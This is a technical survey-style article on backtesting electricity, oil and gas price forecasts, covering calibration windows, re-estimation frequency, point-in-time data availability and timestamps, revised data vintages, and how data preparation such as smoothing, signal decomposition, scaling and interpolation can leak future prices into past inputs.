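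Estimating weights to combine forecasts from different windows requires separate data. *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022) pools forecasts from 673 windows, one for each length from 56 to 728 days, all ending on the same day. It uses the first 182 days of forecasts only to set the weights, then scores the combined forecast on later days. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026), a study of battery trading, still mixes short and long windows, averaging over windows of 42, 70, 315 and 322 days.

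### Fitting on similar days

All these windows consist of consecutive days, but a cold, windless evening may have more in common with one last winter than with yesterday's. *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices* (2022) looks for dates when the behaviour of German prices changed, then fits the model only to selected periods between them. This improved accuracy significantly over common approaches, but raised the computing time for 24 hourly forecasts from 0.83 to 4.97 seconds.

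In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka (2025) select individual days to estimate the model on. Their method, ARHNN, compares the day to be forecast with each day in the past two years on eight measures, including the previous day's prices, the forecast of demand left after wind and solar output, and the prices of coal, gas and carbon allowances. It keeps the *k* most similar days and fits an ordinary regression to them. To set *k*, the method finds the value that would have worked best for each day of a recent validation period. It then makes a forecast with each of those values and averages the results.

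They tested it on prices from Germany, Spain and New England for 2021 to 2024, against three benchmarks that use the same regression. The error measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses more weight than the MAE does.

| Market and year | One 728-day window | Average of 6 windows | Average of all 673 windows | ARHNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2021 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 25.3 | 23.3 |
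| Germany 2022 | 50.5 | 43.8 | 45.1 | 41.9 |
| Germany 2023 | 29.3 | 23.9 | 27.2 | 22.6 |
| Germany 2024 | 36.8 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 34.0 |
| Spain 2021 | 19.9 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 |
| Spain 2022 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 28.9 |
| Spain 2023 | 19.3 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Spain 2024 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 14.5 |

ARHNN beat all three benchmarks in every one of the twelve combinations of market and year except Spain in 2023. Its largest lead over the six-window average was in New England in 2024, where its error was 13.2 dollars against 15.2. In Germany and Spain, most of the improvement over the single 728-day window came from averaging alone. In Germany in 2023, averaging six windows cut the error from 29.3 to 23.9 euros, and selecting similar days lowered it further to 22.6.

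The benchmark uses the same six windows as the 2018 study by Marcjasz and colleagues, who could compare many combinations on their own test data. Prices from 2021 to 2024 did not exist then, so they are a fair test of that choice. The six-window average beat the single 728-day window in eleven of the twelve cases, which is good evidence that the earlier result was not luck.

ARHNN needed about 15 minutes to produce four years of forecasts for New England. A simplified version that always uses the 182 most similar days took 1.3 seconds and beat the six-window average in ten of the twelve cases. Serafin and Nitka also plotted the error for every possible number of similar days, *k*. The best *k* was about 100 or lower in volatile periods and between 200 and 300 when prices were lower. These values were known only afterwards, so a backtest that switched between them by calendar year would use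 future information.

Lower errors did not bring the highest profits. When Serafin and Nitka used the forecasts to trade a simulated battery in the day-ahead auctions, the full ARHNN method did not earn the most in any of the twelve cases. In Germany in 2021, it had the lowest error but earned 5,125 euros, while the six-window average earned 5,534.

### How often to re-estimate

Frequent re-estimation helps more when the window is short. Suppose the 20-euro jump happens the day after a refit. Over the next 60 days, leaving noise aside, a 60-day mean is off by 10.2 euros on average if the analyst refits it every day and by 15 if every 30 days. With a 364-day window, the figures are 18.4 and 19.2, because one more month of data barely changes a year-long average. Frequent refits also matter less for models that use yesterday's price as an input, since that price reflects the jump even while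 the coefficients stay the same.

*ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) compared weekly and monthly retraining of models that set bids for daily auctions in the German market for control reserve, the standby capacity that grid operators buy to keep supply and demand in balance. Retraining changed revenue only marginally, and some models earned less with it. The test period was one-seventh of the data, so retraining could add only a little to the original training data. Daily retraining would have taken about 30 times the computing resources of monthly retraining, and the study left it out on the assumption that the market does not change significantly from one day to the next. The result is therefore weak evidence about daily refits on a short window, or about retraining in a market crisis.

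The usual argument for daily re-estimation is realism. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* points out that forecasters in live markets often retrain every day, so a realistic one-year test needs 365 fits. Every model in a comparison should be re-estimated on the same schedule, or one may win because its parameters were estimated more recently.

An analyst can also re-estimate some parts of a model daily and keep others fixed. Koechlin, Bovera and Secchi (2026), in *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series*, forecast the auction's supply and demand curves and take the price from the point where they cross. They summarise each curve by a few numbers. Every day they recompute how to summarise the curves and refit the forecasting model, using the last 364 days. They chose how many numbers to use per curve only once, on data from before the test year.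 They cite the work of Marcjasz and Hubicka to justify the one-year window, although the three-year window did better in Nord Pool.

Refitting a model daily takes little computing time in live use but a lot in a backtest. Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri (2026), in *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, timed six methods that select useful inputs from 562 candidates. They refitted each method daily on a 731-day window, for 1,461 test days in six European price areas. The slowest daily refit took a little over two minutes, which is fast enough for a trader who has half an hour before the auction.

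For Germany, a daily refit with LASSO, a widely used method that shrinks many coefficients to zero, took between 50 and 115 seconds. At that rate, the 1,461 refits in the full test take between 20 and 47 hours on one processor thread, and trying five window lengths takes between four and ten days. Refitting weekly would reduce a single run to between three and seven hours. A newer method, which adds one input at a time until none of the remaining inputs passes a significance test, took two to three seconds per daily refit, or about an hour for the full test. It was also at least as accurate on average. Its error across the six areas was 0.50 times that of repeating the previous week's prices, compared with 0.51 for LASSO. With a method that fast, an analyst can refit daily and still compare several window lengths on the validation period of every round.

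## Was the data available when the decision had to be made?

A value dated before the forecast origin may not have been available then. The provider may have released it hours later or corrected it the following month. To keep such values out of the test, an analyst needs point-in-time data, meaning data stored or reconstructed as they stood at a given past moment.

Alfalah measured how easily a test on British power auctions can use data that was not yet available when the decision had to be made. The study compares the timestamps of 128,656 forecasts of wind output, solar output and demand with the gate closures of the day-ahead auction (09:50) and the first intraday auction (17:30). It covers 1,734 delivery days from January 2022 to September 2026.

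### Three timestamps for one forecast

Weather centres start their models at fixed hours, usually 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. (UTC, coordinated universal time, matches British clock time in winter and is an hour behind it in summer.) A commercial vendor converts the weather into megawatts and sends its clients a forecast run, a complete set of values for the coming days. Alfalah's archive, from the vendor Energy Quantified, holds runs from ten weather-model configurations. They include the American GFS, the German ICON and several versions of the model run by ECMWF, the European weather centre. Each run has three timestamps:

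- The issue time is when the weather model started. The archive also uses it as the run's label.
- The publication time is when clients could first download the run.
- The finalisation time is when its values stopped changing. The vendor publishes a run gradually, as later forecast hours arrive, and keeps only the final values.

The table gives the median delay after the issue time, in hours.

| Weather model | Publication | Finalisation |
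|---|---|---|
| ICON | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| GFS | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| ECMWF, single high-resolution forecast | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| ECMWF, ensemble of many forecasts | 6.7 | 7.7 |

The vendor documents these timestamps only briefly, so Alfalah checked them by querying the vendor's interface every minute for one evening. All three new runs appeared between 1 and 36 seconds after their recorded publication times.

For each delivery day, the analyst must decide which run the simulated trader would have used. Alfalah compares three rules, each of which takes the most recently issued run that meets a condition. As before, *g* is gate closure and Δ is the action margin, the time a trader needs to act.

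| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Issue-time rule (Alfalah's "naive rule") | Issue time ≤ *g* |
| Publication rule | Publication time ≤ *g* − Δ |
| Finalisation rule | Finalisation time ≤ *g* − Δ |

The issue-time rule is the easiest to use because archives label runs by issue time. However, a request for "the latest run issued before the gate" can return a run that clients received hours after the gate.

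### The same run in winter and summer

Take the GFS run issued at 06 UTC. Clients typically receive it at about 09:33 UTC, and its values stop changing at about 11:13. The day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 on the British clock all year, which is 09:50 UTC in winter but 08:50 UTC in summer. With no action margin, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Winter, gate at 09:50 UTC | Summer, gate at 08:50 UTC |
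|---|---|---|
| Issue-time rule | 06 UTC run, out for 17 minutes and still changing | 06 UTC run, not out for another 43 minutes |
| Publication rule | 06 UTC run | 00 UTC run |
| Finalisation rule | 00 UTC run | 00 UTC run |

For GFS, the issue-time rule selected an unpublished run on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days, so an analyst who checked only winter days would have found almost no errors.

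Even in winter, the 06 UTC run is not entirely safe to use. The trader could see it at 09:50, but the archive holds the values from 11:13, and nobody can tell how much they changed in between. The finalisation rule avoids this problem by using the 00 UTC run instead. The rule may be too strict, because the archive records one finalisation time for the whole run, which extends up to 16 days ahead, and the values for the next day may have settled much earlier.

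The next table gives the percentage of delivery days on which the issue-time rule selected a wind forecast that had not yet been published. The results for solar output and demand are almost identical, because the vendor produces all three forecasts from the same weather runs.

| Weather model | Day-ahead, summer | Day-ahead, winter | Intraday, summer | Intraday, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 99.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
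| ICON, main runs | 23.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ICON, short-range runs | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| ECMWF, 00 and 12 UTC runs | 0.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 57.0 |
| ECMWF, 06 and 18 UTC runs | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Leakage depends on how long before gate closure the latest forecast run started. ECMWF's 00 UTC run is published before 06:00, hours before the day-ahead auction closes, but its 06 UTC run is published shortly before noon, which is always too late. Six of the ten configurations supplied a run that had not yet been published on more than 99% of days at one of the two gates.

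### Clock changes, drifting delays and action margins

An analyst who uses publication times can still introduce leakage by entering the gate as 09:50 UTC all year. In summer the auction closes at 08:50 UTC, so the backtest would admit runs published up to an hour too late. With this mistake, the publication rule selected an unpublished GFS run for the day-ahead auction on 98.9% of summer days, and the finalisation rule selected an ICON run that was still changing on 94.6%. The British day-ahead gate was also at 11:00 until the end of 2020, so a backtest that starts earlier needs the gate closure that applied on each date.

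Publication delays also change over time. ICON's 06 UTC run took a median of 2.68 hours to appear in late 2021 and 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026. It misses the summer gate when the delay exceeds about 2.83 hours, which happened on almost every summer day of 2026. The 23.5% in the table is therefore an average of earlier years with little leakage and a 2026 summer with leakage almost every day. ECMWF's delays, by contrast, fell by 0.6 to 1.4 hours from late 2024. Its 12 UTC run used to come out at about 17:47 UTC, too late for the winter intraday auction, but now usually arrives in time.

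This drift also affects correctly built data. Under the publication rule, the ICON forecast available for the summer day-ahead auction was about 2.8 hours old from 2022 to 2025 and about 8.8 hours old in 2026. A model fitted on the earlier years would have received older forecasts in 2026 even if the analyst had made no error. This is distribution drift, a change over time in how inputs and prices behave and relate to each other.

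A backtest with no action margin assumes that the trader can process a forecast and submit orders instantly. For most combinations of weather model, auction and season, any margin from zero to two hours selects the same run. But for most of the period, ICON's 06 UTC run came out about four minutes before the summer gate, so a trader who needed five minutes to act would have had to use the 00 UTC run, which is six hours older. At the winter gate, a margin of about 20 minutes has the same effect on a trader who uses GFS.

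### How leaked forecasts change the measured accuracy

Selecting the wrong run does not necessarily make the forecasts look better. Alfalah compared the forecasts selected by the issue-time and finalisation rules on 882 delivery days from January 2024 to May 2026, with no action margin. The study scores both against the outturn, which is the measured value of generation or demand after the event. The apparent accuracy gain from using the issue-time rule is

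$$G = \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{finalisation}} - \text{MAE}_{\text{issue}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{finalisation}}}$$

A positive *G* means the leaky rule makes the forecasts look more accurate than those a trader could safely have used. The table's middle column gives the average difference between the two selections as a percentage of the mean outturn.

| Forecast and auction | Difference in inputs | *G*, all days | *G*, summer |
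|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, ECMWF, day-ahead | 6.1% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Wind, GFS, day-ahead | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Wind, ICON, day-ahead | 3.1% | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| Solar, GFS, day-ahead | 6.1% | 0.6% | −0.3% |
| Demand, GFS, day-ahead | 1.3% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Demand, ICON, day-ahead | 0.9% | 13.5% | 24.2% |
| Demand, GFS, intraday | 0.4% | −4.6% | −8.6% |

For wind, most of the gain is what one would expect from a newer weather forecast. A wind forecast that is one day older is 25% to 35% less accurate, so a six-hour difference matters. The study does not explain why ICON shows no gain, even though the two rules chose different runs on nearly every summer day.

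Age cannot explain the results for demand. A demand forecast that is a whole day older is only 1.5% to 3% less accurate, so six hours should cost well under 1%, yet the gain from GFS was 18%. Alfalah therefore scored every run issued in the two days before delivery and found a daily cycle. On the day before delivery, the GFS-based demand forecasts had these errors:

| Run | 00 UTC | 06 UTC | 12 UTC | 18 UTC |
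|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, megawatts | 920 | 751 | 787 | 851 |

The 06 UTC run is the most accurate, and each later run is worse despite using newer weather data. For the day-ahead auction, the issue-time rule selects the 06 UTC run and the finalisation rule selects the 00 UTC run, the worst of the four. The drop from 920 to 751 is 18%, which matches the measured gain. For the summer intraday auction, the issue-time rule selects the 12 UTC run and the finalisation rule selects the more accurate 06 UTC run, so *G* is negative. The same cycle appears with all three weather models, which suggests that it comes from how the vendor processes demand, but Alfalah could not establish the cause.

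An analyst cannot correct a leaky backtest by subtracting a standard amount from its results. The percentages come from one vendor's archive and one country, and the accuracy comparison covers only three weather models. Another vendor's demand forecasts may have no such cycle. Alfalah also measured only the inputs and left the effect on trading profit for future work. A price model that gives little weight to the demand forecast might hardly be affected, but one that relies on it could perform worse in live trading for no obvious reason, because it was trained on the 06 UTC run and now receives the 00 UTC run.

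### Forecasts with "day-ahead" in the name

Many studies use free forecasts from grid operators instead of a vendor's archive, but these have timing problems too. According to *New on SMARD*, from the German energy regulator (Bundesnetzagentur), grid operators produce their day-ahead forecasts of renewable output by 18:00. The German day-ahead auction closes at noon, so a forecast that is "day-ahead" relative to delivery may have come out six hours too late for the auction. *Planned Production Solar and Wind*, on the transparency platform of the European Energy Exchange (EEX), gives a similar deadline of 16:00 UTC, with an update at 06:00 UTC the next morning.

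The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) requires grid operators to publish demand forecasts at least two hours before day-ahead gate closure. They must also update a forecast whenever it changes significantly, so a file with one value per hour may contain a version from after the auction. The regulation requires the central platform to time-stamp and archive all updates, which should let an analyst recover the version available before the auction.

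Researchers often ignore when their data became available. Alfalah notes that the open benchmark in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* provides one forecast per delivery day and does not account for its release time. Comparisons between models may still be sound, since every model receives the same inputs. The error is a less reliable guide to live trading, where a bidder at noon has to use whatever forecast was available that morning.

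### Measured values that arrive late or change

Providers publish outturns soon after the event but keep correcting them. Alfalah downloaded British data for January 2024 to May 2026 twice, in June and October 2026, and compared the copies. Wind output figures had changed for each of the last 32 days before the first download, typically by 0.9%. Demand figures for the same 32 days had changed by 0.2% to 0.3%. Solar output figures had changed for only 13 days in May, but typically by 4.4%. None of the roughly 63,000 auction prices had changed.

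Older outturns had not changed, which fits a monthly cycle of corrections but does not prove one. The comparison also misses any correction made before the first download, such as those in the first hours after publication. The vendor overwrites old values, so nobody can recover them from its archive. For wind, the corrections Alfalah could see are much smaller than the 5% to 6% difference between forecast runs, so they are probably the lesser problem for a price model.

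Revised values are suitable for scoring a forecast, because the aim is to compare it with what really happened. But the inputs and the most recent outcomes in the estimation window should be the values that a trader had at the forecast origin.

Imbalance data can take much longer to arrive. Narajewski and Ziel (2018), in *Econometric modelling and forecasting of intraday electricity prices*, forecast the average German intraday price over the last hours of trading. They make each forecast 3 hours and 15 minutes before delivery, which is 16:45 for power delivered at 20:00. Grid operators publish the imbalance volume 15 minutes after each quarter-hour ends, so the newest figure available at 16:45 covers 16:15 to 16:30. The figure for 16:30 to 16:45 comes out at 17:00. *Directional Price Forecasting in the Continuous Intraday Market* (2025) gives the same maximum delay for recent data. Narajewski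 and Ziel left out imbalance prices because at the time they were published two months late. A delay like that also affects strategies that learn from their own settled profits.

Their results show how much a few hours of newer information can reduce forecast error. Using the day-ahead price as the forecast for hourly contracts gave an MAE of 5.00 euros. Using the average price of trades in the 15 minutes before the forecast origin reduced it to 3.33 euros, and none of their models did significantly better. A backtest that sets the forecast origin an hour or two too late could therefore show a larger improvement over that average than any of their models achieved.

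Some markets publish a provisional price first. The Belgian grid operator, for example, estimates the imbalance price every minute during the quarter-hour. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) explains that a switch between shortage and surplus in the last minutes can change the final price drastically. An analyst testing a strategy that reacts within the quarter-hour needs the minute-by-minute estimates, because the final price also depends on what happens after the strategy's decision.

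### Reconstructed weather in place of forecasts

Old weather forecasts can be hard to obtain, so some researchers use a reanalysis instead. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining a weather model with measurements, including those from the hour in question. *R²Energy* (Sheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark with 10.7 million hourly records from 902 Chinese wind and solar stations. Each model receives the reanalysis for the hours it has to forecast, as though it were a weather forecast.

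Sheng and colleagues deliberately use reanalysis data instead of weather forecasts, and call it a "perfect prognosis" proxy. Forecasts contain errors, which would make it harder to see how well each model converts weather into power. Sheng and colleagues also describe their procedure as "leakage-free", meaning that all models have identical access to future weather. That makes the comparison fair, but a trader never has this information, so the models' errors are likely to be lower than in real use.

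The ranking of the models might also change. Sheng and colleagues found that how a model uses the weather input matters more than its complexity, and that one of the most stable models takes in the weather again at each forecast hour. A model that relies this closely on the weather input could lose the most accuracy when that input is wrong. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with archived weather forecasts selected by publication time.

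### Oil and gas data as they stood at the time

Oil and gas models often use monthly statistics on production, consumption and stocks, which arrive months late and change afterwards. Economists deal with this by collecting vintages. Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018) define a vintage as the history of a series as forecasters saw it at a given time. The June 2008 vintage of oil production, for example, contains every monthly figure that a forecaster had in June 2008, including those that later proved wrong.

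In *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, Baumeister and Kilian (2011) built a collection of data vintages for oil, one for each month from 1991 to 2010. Much of the data came from back issues of the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Monthly Energy Review*, which had no electronic edition before 1996.

| Series | Latest month covered by an issue | Average number of revisions |
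|---|---|---|
| Price US refiners paid for imported crude oil | 3 months earlier (2 from August 2005) | 1.2 |
| World crude oil production | 3 months earlier | 8.6 |
| US crude oil stocks | 1 month earlier | 1.5 |
| Petroleum stocks in OECD countries | 6 months earlier | 7.6 |

They filled the missing months with simple estimates called nowcasts. For example, they assumed that the refiners' price had moved in line with West Texas Intermediate (WTI), a benchmark US crude oil whose price is known immediately. They then forecast the inflation-adjusted price of oil from January 1992 to June 2010, once with the vintages and once with the final, revised data.

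The table shows the mean squared error of one-month-ahead forecasts divided by that of a no-change forecast. The 12-month model is a vector autoregression, which forecasts several series from one another's recent values. The 24-month version uses a longer history and a statistical method that keeps its many coefficients from fitting noise.

| Model | Refiners' price, vintages | Refiners' price, revised data | WTI, vintages | WTI, revised data |
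|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month model | 0.750 | 0.674 | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| 24-month model | 0.806 | 0.735 | 0.864 | 0.852 |

With revised data, the 12-month model appears to reduce the squared error for the refiners' price by 33%, but with the data available at the time, the reduction would have been 25%. Six months ahead, the apparent reduction falls from about 6% to less than 1%. The differences are smaller for WTI, whose price is not revised.

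Baumeister and Kilian also replaced one series at a time with its final values to find out which one mattered. Using the final refiners' price, which is the price being forecast, reduced the 24-month model's ratio from 0.806 to 0.760, about two-thirds of the full improvement. Using final figures for world oil production made no difference, even though that series had the most revisions. The number of revisions is therefore a poor guide to how much they affect forecast accuracy.

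Natural gas data have similar delays. *Forecasting Natural Gas Prices in Real Time* (Baumeister, Huber and colleagues, 2025) uses vintages from January 1991 to February 2024, each missing the latest one to three months of US production data. It fills the gaps with nowcasts, for example by assuming that consumption equals that of the same month a year earlier, and re-estimates every model on each new vintage. Where no vintages exist, as for a temperature-based index of household energy demand, it assumes that the data were never revised and applies a one-month publication delay.

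A realistic test should also include all the data that was available at the time. When Baumeister and colleagues forecast the next month's average gas price, repeating the last trading day's price gave a 33% lower squared error than repeating the past month's average. A test that uses only monthly averages leaves out that daily price, even though it was public when the forecast was made.

Revisions can be large enough to change a trader's view of the market. Monthly statistics put US oil demand in May 2024 at 20.8 million barrels a day, a record for the season and 800,000 barrels a day above the weekly estimates (BOE Report, 2024). The monthly figure came out about two months later, so a backtest that uses it for trades in May relies on information that traders did not yet have. Choosing a different source can reduce the problem. Texas regulators consistently revise their oil production figures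 upwards as late reports arrive, while EIA estimates for the state allow for those reports and usually change little.

### An audit of the timestamps

Alfalah proposes an audit that needs neither prices nor a forecasting model, so an analyst can complete it before fitting a model. The steps below follow that audit, with additions for changes in market timetables and for monthly oil and gas data.

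1. Collect the issue, publication and finalisation times of every forecast run. If the vendor does not supply them, query its interface every minute and record when each run appears and when it last changes.
2. Write each gate closure in the market's local time and convert it to UTC separately for every delivery day. Check whether the timetable changed during the test.
3. Choose an action margin and state it. List the runs that would change with a shorter or longer margin.
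4. Select runs by finalisation time, then repeat the selection by publication time. If the two give different runs, report how much the results differ.
5. Recompute the publication delays regularly and track the age of the selected runs. A sudden jump may mean that delays have changed or that timestamps are missing. In mid-2024, for example, gaps in ECMWF's finalisation times made the finalisation rule go back to runs several days old.
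6. Use outturns only after a delay long enough for corrections, or use first-published values if someone saved them. For British outturns, 32 days is the minimum suggested by Alfalah's comparison. For monthly oil and gas statistics, fit each model on the vintage of that month.
7. From now on, save the latest published forecasts and their values shortly before every gate. After some months, this record will contain what the archive lacks, the values that traders could see at the time.
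8. Publish these choices with the results, along with the percentage of delivery days on which the issue-time rule would have selected a different run.

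## How can data preparation carry future prices into the past?

An analyst who selects every input by its publication time can still let future prices into a model when preparing the data. The analyst usually smooths prices, scales them, fills gaps and turns them into features, the calculated inputs from which a model makes its forecast. If the calculation for Tuesday uses Wednesday's price, the feature contains future information, even though Tuesday's own price was published in time.

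*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The target is the quantity a model predicts. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counts 294 papers with such errors, drawing on reviews from 17 fields. It distinguishes eight types of leakage, and the table applies five of them to energy prices.

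| Type of leakage | Example | Does time order prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on data later than the test | Fitting on 2022 and testing on 2021 | Yes |
| Preparing training and test data together | Smoothing the full price history | No |
| Selecting inputs on the full dataset | Keeping the 20 inputs that best track prices over all years | No |
| Using illegitimate inputs | Forecasting the 18:00 price from the 17:00 price of the same auction | No |
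| Testing on unrepresentative data | Deleting price spikes from the test period | No |

### A moving average that contains tomorrow's price

Take a price that follows a random walk, so that each day's change is independent of all earlier ones and zero on average. Nobody can forecast its direction. An analyst smooths it with a centred three-day average, the mean of yesterday's, today's and tomorrow's prices, and uses the gap between this average and today's price as a feature. With *p* for the price and $c_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$ for the daily change, the gap is

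$$\frac{p_{t-1} + p_t + p_{t+1}}{3} - p_t = \frac{c_{t+1} - c_t}{3}$$

For prices of 50, 52 and 55 euros, the average is 52.33, which is 0.33 above the middle price. This gap is a third of the difference between the next price change (3) and the last one (2).

Half of the gap's variance comes from the next change, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. If the changes are normally distributed, the sign of the gap matches the sign of the next change 75% of the time. When the last and next changes have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the gap always has the sign of the next one. When they have the same sign, the gap shares it only if the next change is larger in size, which happens in half of those cases. A rule that buys or sells on the sign of the gap would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 11.

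With a trailing average of today and the two days before, the gap is $-(2c_t + c_{t-1})/3$. It contains only past changes, and its sign is right 50% of the time.

A walk-forward split does not remove the leak, because the analyst calculated the feature before splitting the data. The row for day 700 already contains the price of day 701, and each later row in the test block also contains the next day's price. The model learns the false relationship in the estimation window, and the same relationship appears in every test row. Purging does not help either, because it removes only rows at the boundary, while every row contains the leak.

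The relationship disappears in live trading. Suppose a regression learned from the leaky rows to forecast the next change as 1.5 times the gap. Its RMSE in the backtest is 0.71 times the standard deviation of the daily changes, 29% lower than the RMSE of a no-change forecast. In live trading, tomorrow's price is not yet available. If the software averages only the two available prices, the gap becomes $-c_t/2$ and the RMSE rises to 1.25 times the standard deviation, 25% higher than that of the no-change forecast.

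### Splitting a price series into components

Signal decomposition, a common step in energy forecasting papers, leaks in much the same way. It splits a series into fast and slow components that add up to the original. The forecaster then predicts each component separately, or gives all of them to one model. Three families of methods are common:

- Empirical mode decomposition (EMD) draws one smooth curve through the local peaks of the series and another through its troughs, then subtracts the average of the two curves. After some repetitions, the remainder is the fastest component. The method subtracts that component from the series and starts again on the rest.
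- Wavelet methods take weighted averages of the values around each date, over short stretches for fast movements and long ones for slow movements.
- Variational mode decomposition (VMD) fits a chosen number of components to the whole series at once, each concentrated around one frequency.

Decomposition methods such as empirical mode decomposition (EMD) use values on both sides of each date. In EMD, for example, Tuesday's price is a peak only if Wednesday's is lower. At the end of the data, EMD has to extrapolate the curves it draws through the peaks and troughs, which makes the components there unreliable. This is called the boundary effect. Decomposing the full history once avoids it on all but the last few dates, but only by using later prices to compute the components for earlier dates.

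*Deep learning models for price forecasting of financial time series* (2023), a review that includes crude oil models, found that most decomposition models leak future prices into past data. Decomposition also remains popular for forecasting electricity prices. *Novel deep hybrid model for electricity price prediction based on dual decomposition* (2025) combines variational mode decomposition (VMD) with a wavelet method. Whether such a model leaks depends on whether the decomposition behind each forecast includes later prices.

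Safari, Price and Chung (2020), in *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting*, measured the difference on electricity demand in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan and on the output of a wind farm there, forecasting one hour ahead. *Carbon Price Forecasting Using Optimized Sliding Window Empirical Wavelet Transform* (2024) made a similar comparison for nine years of emission allowance prices in the Chinese province of Guangdong. The table gives the RMSE divided by that of the same type of model without decomposition, so a value below 1 means that decomposition appeared to help. (The carbon figures are converted from R², the share of the price's variance that the forecasts explain.)

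| Series | Full history decomposed once | Training data decomposed once, test data step by step | Only past data at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan demand | 0.49 | 2.74 | not tested |
| Saskatchewan wind output | 0.39 | 1.41 | not tested |
| Guangdong carbon price | 0.30 | 1.16 | 0.49 |

The middle column shows how a model trained on leaky components performs in live use. During training it received components that later data had already corrected, but in the test it received the unreliable ones from the end of the series. As in the random-walk example, it did worse than a model without the feature. When the carbon study decomposed the validation data together with the training data, the relative error rose further, to 1.49, because the leak then also distorted the choice of settings.

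The carbon study's last figure, 0.49, suggests that decomposition can help even without leakage, but the evidence is mixed. Only the empirical wavelet transform improved on the plain neural network. R² was 0.869 for the plain network, 0.868 with VMD in the same sliding window, and 0.831 with another wavelet method. The plain network was also an easy benchmark to beat, because it forecast too low when prices moved sharply.

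In *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024) tested three decomposition methods on six series, including wind speed and solar radiation. Decomposing the full series cut a neural network's error by 91% in one case. With past data only, all three methods did slightly worse on every series than the same network without decomposition. Most of the false improvement came from the fastest-changing components, which contain the most information about the next value.

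Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *VMDNet*, report a small gain for a model that decomposes each 336-hour input window separately. They did not test a leaky version, so their result measures only what leak-free decomposition adds. For Polish electricity demand up to 336 hours ahead, the mean squared error was 0.231 with VMD and 0.249 without it. The full model also processes each component in its own branch of the network. When they kept VMD but merged the branches, the error rose to 0.274, worse than with no decomposition, so the gain depends on the network's design as well as on VMD.

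Feng and colleagues also warn against a common partial fix, splitting the data first and then decomposing the training and test periods separately, because the components for the first test day still depend on the rest of the test period.

The safe procedure is to decompose only a window of data ending at each forecast origin, and to build the training rows in the same way. Gao, Du and colleagues (2021) do this for Australian electricity demand in *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning*, and pass only the most recent part of each decomposed window to the model. Repeating the decomposition need not be slow, since one window took about 1.7 milliseconds in *VMDNet*.

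### Scaling, gaps, outliers and the choice of inputs

Scaling prices by their full-period mean can create a false signal even on a random walk. If today's price is above that mean, later prices tend to be lower, because they are included in the mean. On a random walk of 1,000 days, a rule that sells above the full-period mean and buys below it would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.5.

An ordinary regression with an intercept gives the same forecasts whatever scaling constants the analyst uses, because its coefficients adjust. Decision trees are also unaffected, because they depend only on the order of the values. The constants do affect neural networks, penalised regressions such as LASSO, and trading rules with fixed thresholds.

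Filling a gap by interpolation uses the price after the gap, which may not have been known when the forecast was made. If Monday's price is 50 euros, Tuesday's is missing and Wednesday's is 56, a straight line gives 53 for Tuesday. The price then rises by 3 euros on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model that expects the last change to repeat will be right after every day filled this way. Carrying Monday's price forward avoids this. Interpolation is harmless if both neighbouring prices were already public when the forecast was made. For example, an analyst forecasting the following day can fill the hour skipped by the spring clock change with the average of the hours around it.

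Removing outliers can leak future prices into the past if the analyst calculates the outlier limits from the full history or uses a filter that compares each price with later ones. For example, a filter that removes only spikes that vanish the next day uses the next day's prices. Deleting spikes from the test period also makes the test too easy. If a model misses by 10 euros in 990 hours and by 300 euros in the other ten, its MAE is 12.9 euros. Without those ten hours, the MAE is 10 euros, or 22% lower. An analyst may limit extreme values in the estimation data, but should score the model on every price that a trader would have faced.

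Selecting inputs on the full history inflates test results more when there are more candidates. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 days of data and 200 inputs that are pure noise. Over the full history, the best input will typically have a correlation of about 0.09 with the next day's price change, and on average the correlation will be just as strong in the last 300 days, the test period. If the analyst selects the input using only the first 700 days, its expected correlation in the test period is zero.

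### Prices from the same auction

A day-ahead auction sets all of the next day's hourly prices at once, but a price file lists them as an hourly series, so an analyst may well use the previous hour's price as an input. A trader bidding on Tuesday morning for Wednesday has none of Wednesday's prices. The latest available are Tuesday's, which Monday's auction set.

If *h* is the position of an hour in the delivery day, from 1 to 24, the price *k* hours earlier is available only if

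$$k \ge h$$

A day-ahead auction sets all 24 hourly prices at once, so when a model forecasts the eighteenth hour, the most recent price it can use is 18 hours older. It also cannot use the delivery day's average price or the prices that the same auction sets for neighbouring countries. It may use its own forecast for 17:00 as an input for 18:00, since a bidder could do the same. A model for the intraday market can use all 24 day-ahead prices.

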